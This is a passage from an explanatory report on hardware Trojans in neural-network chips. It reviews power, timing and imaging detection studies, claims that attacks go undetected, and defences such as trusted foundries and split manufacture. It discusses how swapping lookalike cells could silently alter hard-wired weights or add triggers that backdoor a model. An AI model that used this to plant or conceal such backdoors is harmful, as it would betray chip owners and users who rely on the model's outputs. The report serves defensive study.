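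Suppose the power consumption of clean chips has a standard deviation of 5%, and a tester compares the average power of a suspect group with that of a clean group. To detect a 3.39% difference nine times out of ten, the tester would need about 46 chips in each group. Detecting a 0.01% difference would take about five million in each. Measuring one part of the chip at a time could make the test more sensitive, because the Trojan would account for a larger share of the measured power.

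However, the tester may not have a clean group. If the foundry changed the masks, the tester might only be able to compare the chips with a simulation of the original design, and an error of a few per cent in the simulation would hide even the larger Trojan.

Sarker and Dofe, in *Unsupervised Detection of Ring-Oscillator Hardware Trojans via Autoencoder Power Analysis*, show how power recordings from a clean circuit can help detect a Trojan. They collected 40,000 recordings from an encryption circuit on an FPGA, half with a Trojan and half without. They trained a neural network to reconstruct the clean recordings, and it reconstructed the Trojan recordings noticeably less accurately. But their Trojan is a ring oscillator, a loop of gates that switches continuously while active. A small circuit that compares a few bits would probably leave a much weaker signal, especially among thousands of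 running multipliers.

*FINN-Tro* cites an experiment in which Lomet and colleagues used power recordings to recover design settings of FINN neural network accelerators, such as how coarsely they round numbers, with over 95% accuracy. These settings affect much of the circuit, so a Trojan made of a few extra gates would be harder to find.

Timing tests often raise the clock speed until a signal arrives too late, which shows how long its path takes. An earlier method compared these delays with those of a clean chip. *LASCA* describes a version for untrusted foundries that doesn't need a clean chip. It learns how delay depends on features such as gate type, gate size and the electrical load of the wiring, then looks for paths whose delays don't fit that pattern.

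This kind of test might find changes that don't affect a chip's overall speed. For example, the Trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built adds no clock cycles, but it could still delay a signal within a cycle, and raising the clock speed might reveal the delay.

### Photographing the chip

If the adversary is at the foundry, the most direct check is to open a finished chip and compare it with the designer's layout. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four chips from successive generations of manufacturing technology. Each generation is named after a feature size in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers.

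The chips had already been made, so the red team changed their layouts rather than the chips themselves. It made ten changes at random positions in each layout, either adding a standard cell (a small ready-made circuit such as a logic gate) or replacing one with another. The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and searched for differences between the images and the layouts without knowing where the changes were.

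| Generation | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, Puschner calls this a reason for "cautious optimism". Dust caused some false alarms, and the team expected a clean room and a better microscope to improve the results.

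In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same photographs with a better method and found all 40 changes. The method locates vias, vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots, and compares their pattern with the average for each type of cell. It raised fewer false alarms on three of the chips but more on the 65-nanometre one, where bright flaws in the images looked like vias.

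They also found that five pairs of cells with different functions had identical via patterns in the 28-nanometre technology, as did one pair each in the 90- and 40-nanometre technologies. Better images may not solve this problem. Most of the pairs are logical opposites, such as a gate that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. The red team placed its changes at random, whereas a skilled adversary would choose the swaps that are hardest to see.

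In a simulated processor design, Dorschel and colleagues disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory by swapping just two cells in the 28-nanometre version and three in the 65-nanometre one. They did not manufacture either version.

A cell swap would be harder to turn into a targeted attack on a neural network chip. A swapped cell is always active, so one that inverts a bit of an activation would affect ordinary answers, and comparing the chip's answers with the trained model's could reveal the change. A Trojan that waits for a particular image needs a trigger circuit. Dorschel and colleagues say a dedicated trigger would take considerably more cell replacements, which gives an inspector more chances to find a replaced cell. If the adversary adds new cells instead, the 2023 results suggest an inspector would find them fairly easily.

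In the 40-nanometre technology, the cell that supplies a constant 1 looks the same as the one that supplies a constant 0. If a designer used these cells to store the bits of a hard-wired weight, an adversary could change the weight by swapping them, without leaving a visible trace. Design software often removes such constants by simplifying the circuit around them, so the risk depends on how the designer builds the chip.

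Designers can avoid the problem with little overhead by not using the cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues tried this on their 28-nanometre processor, where it increased area by 0.013%, delay by 0.047% and power consumption by 0.022%. An adversary could still insert one of the banned cells, but the original layout would contain no lookalike for it to replace.

#### What this kind of imaging misses

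Dorschel and colleagues consider only an adversary who swaps standard cells. They say no defence is practical against a foundry with essentially unlimited freedom. Such a foundry could, for example, change a transistor's doping without changing its shape. Special imaging can show doping, but using it across a whole chip would be expensive.

Photographs of the lowest layer also show little of the wiring above it. In HC1, metal layers hold the weights, so altering a weight would probably not change how the back of the chip looks. An inspector would have to remove and photograph the metal layers too, or compare the chip's calculations with the model's.

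Inspecting a large chip would also take a long time. Imaging just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took about 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years to cover HC1's 815 square millimetres, and HC1 has finer details. Using several faster microscopes could shorten the work, and an inspector could start with the circuits near the final scores, but a complete examination would still be a major project.

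### Claims that Trojans escape detection

Researchers who design Trojans usually claim that their work is hard to detect, but they have tested only some of these claims.

| Attack | What the researchers tested | What they only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | The network's answers to the test images stay the same | Imaging, functional tests and power measurements would probably fail |
| Warnecke and colleagues | Accuracy on unmarked images is about the same as after ordinary rounding, and the Trojan adds no clock cycles | Examining the circuit closely enough is out of reach in practice |
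| *FINN-Tro* | The compiler's own check misses the Trojan, and the chip's speed hardly changes | Ordinary measurements of power and circuit size would have difficulty finding it |
| *HAMLOCK* | Several tools for finding model backdoors fail | Functional tests and power measurements are impractical |

Clements and Lao have the weakest case that their Trojan would escape detection, because they never designed the trigger circuit. Warnecke and colleagues built their Trojan, so their case is stronger. They argue that an inspector would struggle to recognise a Trojan in an unfamiliar circuit, which is reasonable for a buyer with no reference to compare the chip against. The argument is much weaker if the foundry is the attacker, because the designer can check the chip against the original layout and spot differences without having to understand what they do.

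The Trojan in *FINN-Tro* changes power consumption by at most 9 milliwatts in a chip that uses about 1.6 or 2.1 watts. That is around half a per cent, which would be hard to notice from one chip's total. But a customer could notice the extra logic blocks by compiling the same network with a clean copy of the software and comparing the two designs.

### Making the attack harder in advance

Dorschel and colleagues recommend securing the design files first, by verifying that the foundry receives exactly the files the designer sent, restricting who can open them and recording every change. They would also routinely use functional tests and power measurements because these are cheap, but only to supplement physical inspection. For hard-wired chips, restricting access to the files also limits who can read the weights.

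Clements and Lao suggest training the network to resist small disturbances, so that the payload has to change more neurons and becomes easier to detect. This might work against their own attack on a middle layer, but it would do little against a Trojan that adds a large number to one of the final scores, because no later layer can correct the result.

#### Trusted foundries

Warnecke and colleagues conclude that security-critical uses of machine learning need a trusted production facility. They note that concerns about the hardware supply chain have led governments to subsidise domestic chip factories, including through the European Chips Act and the US CHIPS and Science Act. Domestic production makes it harder for a foreign government to pressure the foundry, but a domestic factory can still employ a dishonest engineer. A trusted foundry also doesn't protect against a Trojan that was already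 in the design, whether in a bought-in core or added by a design house, because the foundry manufactures the design it receives.

A trusted foundry might offer only older technology, which would make the chip larger, slower or less efficient. Older technology would also make the chip easier to inspect, as the 2023 results for 40 nanometres and above suggest. This could be a sensible trade-off for a small network in a medical device, but a language model with billions of hard-wired weights might not fit on such a chip.

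Warnecke and colleagues describe two ways to protect a design before it reaches the foundry. The company can keep it secret and vet everyone who handles it, or publish it so that outsiders can look for tampering. Publishing the full design of a hard-wired chip would also reveal the model's weights, so publishing suits a public model such as Llama much better than a secret one.

#### Splitting manufacture between two factories

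In split manufacture, one factory makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and another adds the remaining layers, so the first factory never sees the complete circuit. Clements and Lao doubt that this would help much with neural networks. They argue, but did not test, that neural network operations are so modular that the missing layers would leave little uncertainty about the circuit.

Their objection is strongest when the aim is to hide what each part of the chip does, because a factory could probably recognise a row of multipliers from the transistors alone. If the weights are in a few metal layers, however, recognising the multipliers would not reveal them. A second factory could add those layers, which might keep the weights from the first. This is an inference from how HC1 stores its weights. Published accounts of the chip name only one manufacturer, TSMC, and no experiment has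 tested how well the idea would work.

If it did work, neither factory would have everything that Clements and Lao's adversary needs. The first could add a trigger circuit but would not know the weights, much like a foundry that makes programmable accelerators. The second would know the weights and could change them but could not add transistors, so an owner could still find its changes by comparing the chip's calculations with the model's.

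Splitting production between two factories would be difficult if the weight layers are close to the transistors, because the second factory would have to make almost all the wiring, including the finest. Both factories would need compatible equipment and have to align their layers precisely. Hiding the weights from the first factory would also be pointless if the model is public. Even with a secret model, the first factory could buy a finished chip, recover the weights from the metal and use them to alter the next batch.
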